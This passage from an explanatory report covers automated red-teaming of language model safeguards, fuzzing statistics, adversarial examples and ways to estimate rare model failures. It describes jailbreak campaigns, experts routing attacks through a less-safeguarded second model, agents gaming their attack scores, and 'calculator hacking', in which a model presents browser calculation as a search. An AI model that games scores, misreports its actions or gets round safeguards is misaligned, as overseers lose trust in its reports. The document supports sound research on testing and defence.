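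Anthropic published more results in November, in an account of the system, called Anvil. Rando, who works at the company, helped announce it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), describes a separate test in which attackers tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. The worst leaks each side found were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage on this test was in speed and breadth.

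These results overturn the claim about who finds the worst failures, at least for the safeguards tested. They do less to weaken the reasons behind it, which concern numerical optimization. Anvil relies mainly on a language model's ability to reason about the target, as a human attacker would, so it does not need a gradient through text. Its success depends heavily on how capable that model is, and stronger versions of Claude generally broke through more often. When Anthropic left the attacking model's own safeguards on, those safeguards blocked up to 97% of test sessions, so an outsider could not get the same results simply by asking a publicly available Claude model.

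### Do people still have more ideas?

Anthropic also compared the variety of the attacks by having Claude sort samples of the human and automated attempts on the biological classifiers into 54 types of strategy. People and Anvil both used 30 of the types, people alone used another 18, and Anvil alone used another six.

The strategies that only people used may reflect a remaining human advantage in insight, but they scored lower, with a median of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. Anvil also had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared types. It seems to have been better at carrying out ideas than at producing a wide range of them. The counts depend on how finely Claude divided the strategies, and six types are too few to conclude much about the strategies Anvil comes up with.

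Even 18 weak strategies could matter to a defender, because a strategy that fails against today's classifier may work against the next one, and a defender relying on a system that never tries it would get no warning. The bounty participants were also many different people, whereas all of Anvil's sessions used closely related models, which may tend to try similar strategies.

### When the rule for success is unclear

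A third test shows how much the comparison can depend on the definition of success. Outside experts tried to get safeguarded Claude models to carry out simulated cyberattacks, and reported success in 11 of 22 combinations of task and model. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic then examined the records and rejected nine of the 11 because the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic's strict definition required the safeguarded model to complete every step itself.

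The experts' success rate was therefore 50%, or 9% under the strict definition. Anvil met the strict definition in all 24 combinations, so it did better than the experts by either measure. Its first success in each combination took between half an hour and three and a half hours. The strict definition makes sense for testing a model's safeguards, but the looser one is fairer to the experts if the question is what a real attacker could do, since an attacker could also use a second model.

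Agents do particularly well when the goal is already expressed as a number. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on the defensive side in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in a language model, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, as measured by public benchmarks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and tried to improve its scores. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not help.

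That comparison favors the agents somewhat, since it uses their best methods and limits the people to one working day. It still suggests that a lack of insight is less of an obstacle than it seems when an agent can test many ideas against a clear score. The same pattern appears in attacks on language models, where the agents in *Claudini* were given a fixed numerical score and beat published methods, though they sometimes gamed the score.

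Gaming is easier to prevent for some targets than for others. An agent attacking an image classifier could game its score by exceeding the perturbation bound or altering the classifier's files. The tester can rule out both by checking the bound and running the images on an untouched copy of the defense. If the score comes from a judge model, the agent can still find answers that the judge misclassifies, even when the judge is kept out of the agent's reach. A test that the agent never saw during its search gives some protection. Chen and colleagues used one, and the best methods also performed well on it and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

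Some flaws in ordinary software also provide no score to start from. *Logic bugs*, such as the online shop's missing permission check, break an unwritten rule about how a program should behave and rarely trigger an automatic detector. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. An agent can often infer the unwritten rule from the code and its documentation. But if it infers the wrong rule, it may report intended behavior as a flaw, and only someone who knows what the program is supposed to do can tell whether the report is correct.

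## What a finished attack campaign tells the defender

An attack campaign leaves the defender with a list of successful attacks, which may be empty, and a count of failed ones. The defender can try to estimate the remaining risk from the failures and use the successes to remove it. Both are easier to do for programs than for learned defenses.

### When a fuzzer finds nothing

Suppose a fuzzer runs for a week without causing a crash. The program may contain no flaw that this fuzzer could trigger, or the fuzzer may have been about to find one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecology to judge which is more likely. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest never catches every species, but the number of rare species in the catch gives a good estimate of how many are missing. *STADS* treats each input as a caught insect and each distinct behavior, such as a path through the program,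 as a species.

The main tool is the *Good-Turing estimate*. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. It estimates the chance U that the next input will show a new behavior:

U ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviors that appeared exactly once. The estimate works because any of the n inputs could have come last. That input would have shown a new behavior only if no other input had shown the same one, which is true of exactly f₁ inputs. If 12 behaviors appeared once each in a million inputs, the estimate is 12 in a million, or 0.0012%.

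A first crash would be a new behavior, so the chance that the next input causes one is at most the chance that it causes any new behavior, provided that a tool such as AddressSanitizer detects the flaw.

Böhme ran AFL with AddressSanitizer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. AFL's display shows how many paths it has found and how long ago it found the last one, but not the chance of finding another. The first day of the run shows what an estimate of that chance adds.

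| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1½ minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The search had slowed about tenfold, but a tester judging by the last row would think it was speeding up. AFL found no crash that day or in the rest of the week.

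The chance of 0.8 in a million applies to each input, and AFL tried about 61 million inputs in the second 12 hours. At that rate, AFL would find up to 47 new paths in another 12 hours, and the program could crash on any of them.

Estimating how many paths exist in total is harder. Böhme uses a formula from ecology, in which f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice:

total ≈ paths found + f₁² / (2 f₂)

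After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, it had found roughly 5,100, 42 of them exactly twice, which gives an estimate of about 5,200. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, so the second estimate was too low and the first was probably too high. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, point out that such estimators are hard to check because nobody knows how much of a large program is reachable. They proposed testing 12 of them on artificial programs built so that the reachable amount is known.

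Böhme's estimates have two further limits. They cover only the inputs that AFL can produce by mutating its starting files, so they give no assurance about an attacker who generates inputs another way. They also assume that the fuzzer draws every input in the same way, whereas AFL builds on inputs it has saved. As a result, the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign, which Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call *adaptive bias* in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. For the four-byte password "bad!", the chance per try starts at about one in 4.3 billion and rises to one in 1,024 once the fuzzer has saved an input with three correct bytes.

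Adaptive bias makes an early estimate look too safe, but the Good-Turing estimator can also be too pessimistic. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme compared it with an estimator that allows for behaviors occurring together. A tester who waited for the Good-Turing estimate to fall below a set level would have wasted seven times as much time as one who used the other estimator. One likely reason is that a single rare input can reach many new blocks of code. If it is the only input to reach 40 blocks, that one draw adds 40 to f₁.

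### The cost of the next flaw

A campaign that finds little is more reassuring if an attacker would need far more computing power to find more. Böhme and Falk (2020) studied this in *Fuzzing*, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four processor-years of fuzzing. With the same fuzzer, twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time, but finding additional flaws in the same time requires exponentially more machines. If each new flaw requires doubling the number of machines, five more flaws require 32 times as many, and ten more require 1,024 times as many.

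They illustrate this with an imaginary case in which Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 100 times as many machines for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines would then find at most five more.

Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by treating a long campaign as a short one run at higher speed. An hour of fuzzing stands for 15 minutes on four machines that share every discovery instantly. Coordinating real machines takes time, so finding new flaws would require even more computing than they estimated.

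This helps defenders only against attackers who use the same fuzzer. A different method can find, with little effort, flaws that the first would almost never reach. Google's agent, for example, found a flaw in SQLite that fuzzing had missed.

### Unreliable comparisons between fuzzers

Silence from a weak fuzzer means less than silence from a strong one, so a defender needs to know which fuzzers are strong. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined the experiments in 32 research papers on fuzzing and found problems in every one. They then spent more than 50,000 processor-hours comparing AFL with AFLFast, the modified version that spends less effort on common paths, to see whether such problems could change a conclusion. They could, in several ways:

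- *Too few runs.* On the tool nm, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. The medians of 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, which reverses the result.
- *Too little time.* On the image converter gif2png, AFL had found nothing after 13 hours, while AFLFast had found nearly 40 crashing inputs. After 24 hours the counts were 39 and 52.
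- *One starting file.* AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in nm when it started from an empty file. From a small valid file it found 24, and AFL found 23.
- *Counting crashes instead of bugs.* AFL's coverage records classed 57,142 crashing inputs for the tool cxxfilt as "unique". Klees and colleagues applied the program's later patches one at a time and found that nine patches fixed them all.

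AFL had by then adopted some of AFLFast's ideas, so the experiment isn't a fair retest of the original AFLFast results, but it does show how easily a single run can mislead. Klees and colleagues recommend doing many runs of at least 24 hours each, comparing the results with a statistical test, using several starting files, and testing on programs whose bugs are already known.

Attacks on learned defenses raise similar problems, since many of them start from random points and stop after a fixed number of steps. A tester can check a fuzzer by planting a bug in a program and seeing whether the fuzzer finds it, but these attacks have no good equivalent of that test. Nobody has a complete list of a large classifier's adversarial examples, so nobody can tell what share of them an attack missed.

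### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly before any attack. Attack A breaks 40 of them and attack B breaks 35, with 20 images broken by both. Together they break

40 + 35 − 20 = 55

images, so at most 45% survive. Like AutoAttack's combined score, this is an upper bound that a third attack could lower. Only a certified defense also comes with a guaranteed minimum.

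Ecologists have a method for estimating animal populations that could also estimate the remaining risk, though perhaps not reliably. They mark the animals from one catch, count how many reappear in a second, and estimate the population from the overlap. The same calculation here gives 40 × 35 / 20 = 70 breakable images, which would leave 30% of the images unbroken after every possible attack.

The calculation works only if the attacks are independent, and attacks on learned defenses seldom are. Suppose a defense blocks gradients by rounding, and two gradient attacks each break the same five of 100 images because those five were already close to a decision boundary. The estimate would be 5 × 5 / 5 = 5 breakable images, even if an attack with BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function for the rounding, could break all 100. The agreement between the two attacks would look like strong evidence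 for the defense, although both failed on the other 95 images because the rounding blocked their gradients.

Good-Turing estimation has the same problem. It assumes that the process generating the draws stays roughly the same, but the attacks that broke published defenses mostly came from someone changing the process. A defender can infer very little about when that will happen from how many times old attacks have failed.

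### No failures in 10,000 prompts

For language models, a tester may simply send many prompts and count the failures. If each prompt has a chance p of causing a failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.03%. At that rate, a service that answered a billion such prompts a day would fail on 300,000 of them.

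Testing more prompts tightens the bound. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on a million variants of simple mathematics questions. Where a model made no mistakes, it reports a failure rate between 0 and 5.3 per million. The formula above would give an upper limit of 3 per million at 95% confidence, and the paper's higher limit corresponds to 99.5% confidence.

Both bounds hold only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, but an attacker chooses prompts because they work. If one prompt in a billion defeats the safeguards, 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

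Even harmless-looking changes of wording can matter this much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards, and estimated how often other models would comply. For one hateful request, Phi-4's estimated compliance rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

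### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Since 2025 researchers have developed several ways to estimate failure rates that ordinary testing can't measure. Most replace a yes-or-no result with a probability. A model that refuses a request once may still comply in one answer out of 5,000, and an estimate of that rate is informative even if the tester never sees the harmful answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst case in a large deployment from a small test.

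1. They estimate for each test query the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behavior.
2. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. They fit a curve on which −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries.
4. They extend the curve to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has −ln p = 10, or about one failure in 22,000 answers, and the worst of 1,000 has −ln p = 8, or about one in 3,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 0.8, so the worst of 100,000 should have −ln p = 5.12, or about one failure in 170 answers.

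Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had evaluated. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts also depend on the later queries resembling the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt to the model, a case they did not study.

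Their method requires the probability for each query, and estimating it by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* instead. They alter the model's internal signals so that it produces harmful answers more readily, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.002% of the time, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, but it requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model that runs on its developer's servers.

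They also sent five models 313 harmful requests, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when sampled once, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 answers. The second figure may include mistakes by the judge model. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would by itself produce a false success on about 63% of the requests. Two of the other models had 10,000-answer totals of 18% and 27%, so the judge is probably more accurate than that, at least on plain refusals.

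Newer methods are designed to use fewer samples or less access. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and uses the model's internal signals to repeatedly shift effort toward half-finished answers that seem likely to end in a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only the model's answers and splits a rare event into several more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extreme one, then an extreme answer has a probability of 0.1³, or one in 1,000. The tester generates new prompts near the worst ones at each stage, so the method can need as few as 200 answers.

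Eshra and colleagues point out that an automated search for failures shows where and how a model fails, but not how common the failures are, because the search moves away from ordinary prompts. Their own probabilities apply to artificial prompts that they generate from random numbers, and they warn against reading these probabilities as failure rates in real use. All these estimates also get worse for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that existing methods can be systematically biased for such events or estimate their probability as zero.

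To avoid artificial prompts, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement before it is released. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them.

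In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4, using an analysis they had fixed in advance. Overall, their predictions were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. They were better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, and these large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. They trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to remove.

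This work gives developers a reasonable way to estimate how often fairly rare failures will affect ordinary users. It is much less useful against an attacker, because the attacker's prompts don't come from any distribution the tester could sample in advance.

### What a patch removes

A successful attack on a program usually exposes one faulty piece of code. The nine patches for cxxfilt fixed 57,142 crashing inputs because the crashes shared a few causes. Developers can also keep a crashing input as a *regression test*, which they run after every later change to check whether the flaw has returned.

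Patches can be wrong, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed, and a correct patch may leave a similar mistake elsewhere in the program. But developers can read the changed lines, and the rest of the program normally behaves as it did before.

This process depends on people, and AI has made finding flaws much faster than fixing them. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software, and used the model itself to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, describes verification, disclosure and patching as the new limit on progress. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. For the open-source projects, Anthropic gives these figures for flaws of high or critical severity:

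| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was right that a flaw existed in 91% of the checked cases, but people agreed with the high or critical rating in only 62%. The stages don't form a strict sequence, because the reported flaws include unchecked findings sent to projects that asked for them.

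Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. This understates the eventual share, because the projects were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public, and some may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But maintainers were still short of time. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies fixed their own code faster than open-source projects did. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Customers of Anthropic's security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that open-source projects rely on volunteers, who have to coordinate with whoever reports the flaw. So writing the patch may be a smaller obstacle than finding someone with the time and authority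 to check and accept it.

### What retraining changes

Developers usually respond to an adversarial image with adversarial training, since there is no faulty line of code to correct. This training adjusts weights that also affect every other answer the model gives.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to think that nothing in the model is broken in the ordinary sense.

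1. Take a photograph of a dog and alter it slightly so that a classifier labels it "cat".
2. Label the altered photograph "cat", although people still see a dog.
3. Do the same throughout the training set, so that the labels look wrong to a person.
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone.
5. Test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new classifier does far better than chance. It could not have learned what a cat looks like to people, so the small alterations must have contained patterns that help to identify cats. Ilyas and colleagues use the term *non-robust features* for patterns that are useful for classification but that an attacker can change without a person noticing. On this account, the model is vulnerable because it uses everything that predicts the label. Removing the vulnerability means giving up some useful information, which fits the finding that adversarial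 training lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

Critics accepted the experiment but disputed how broadly its conclusion applies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that taught a new classifier nothing useful about ordinary images, so at least some adversarial examples seem to be plain errors. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a new model can also learn from another model's ordinary mistakes. The wrong labels still carry information about what the first model learned, so the effect may not be specific to adversarial patterns.

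The dispute over whether adversarial examples are features or bugs matters less for repair than it might seem. If they are features, retraining has to change what the model relies on. If many are bugs, they are still spread across millions of weights, and no one knows how to fix a common cause, as the cxxfilt patches did. Either way, the developer can measure the improvement only with the attacks available, and adversarial training protects poorly against kinds of attack it didn't include.

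Jailbreaks are also awkward to repair because regression tests work badly on them. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time before retraining and then fails in all of 100 attempts afterward, its success rate could still be as high as 3%, so the test hasn't shown any improvement. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a success. That result would still cover only one wording, and the rewordings that Angell and colleagues tried could change the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude.

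Retraining can also bring back or worsen behavior that nobody meant to change. OpenAI had identified calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, yet it occurred 35 times per 100,000 in GPT-5.4. In simulated coding work inside the company, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories OpenAI tracked. These models differ in many ways, so the figures don't show what a single targeted repair would do.

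Retraining can also protect more broadly than a patch, which fixes only the flaw it addresses. A model that learns to refuse one kind of request may also refuse related ones that no tester has tried. For example, the training methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents found also worked on a test that the agents had never seen.
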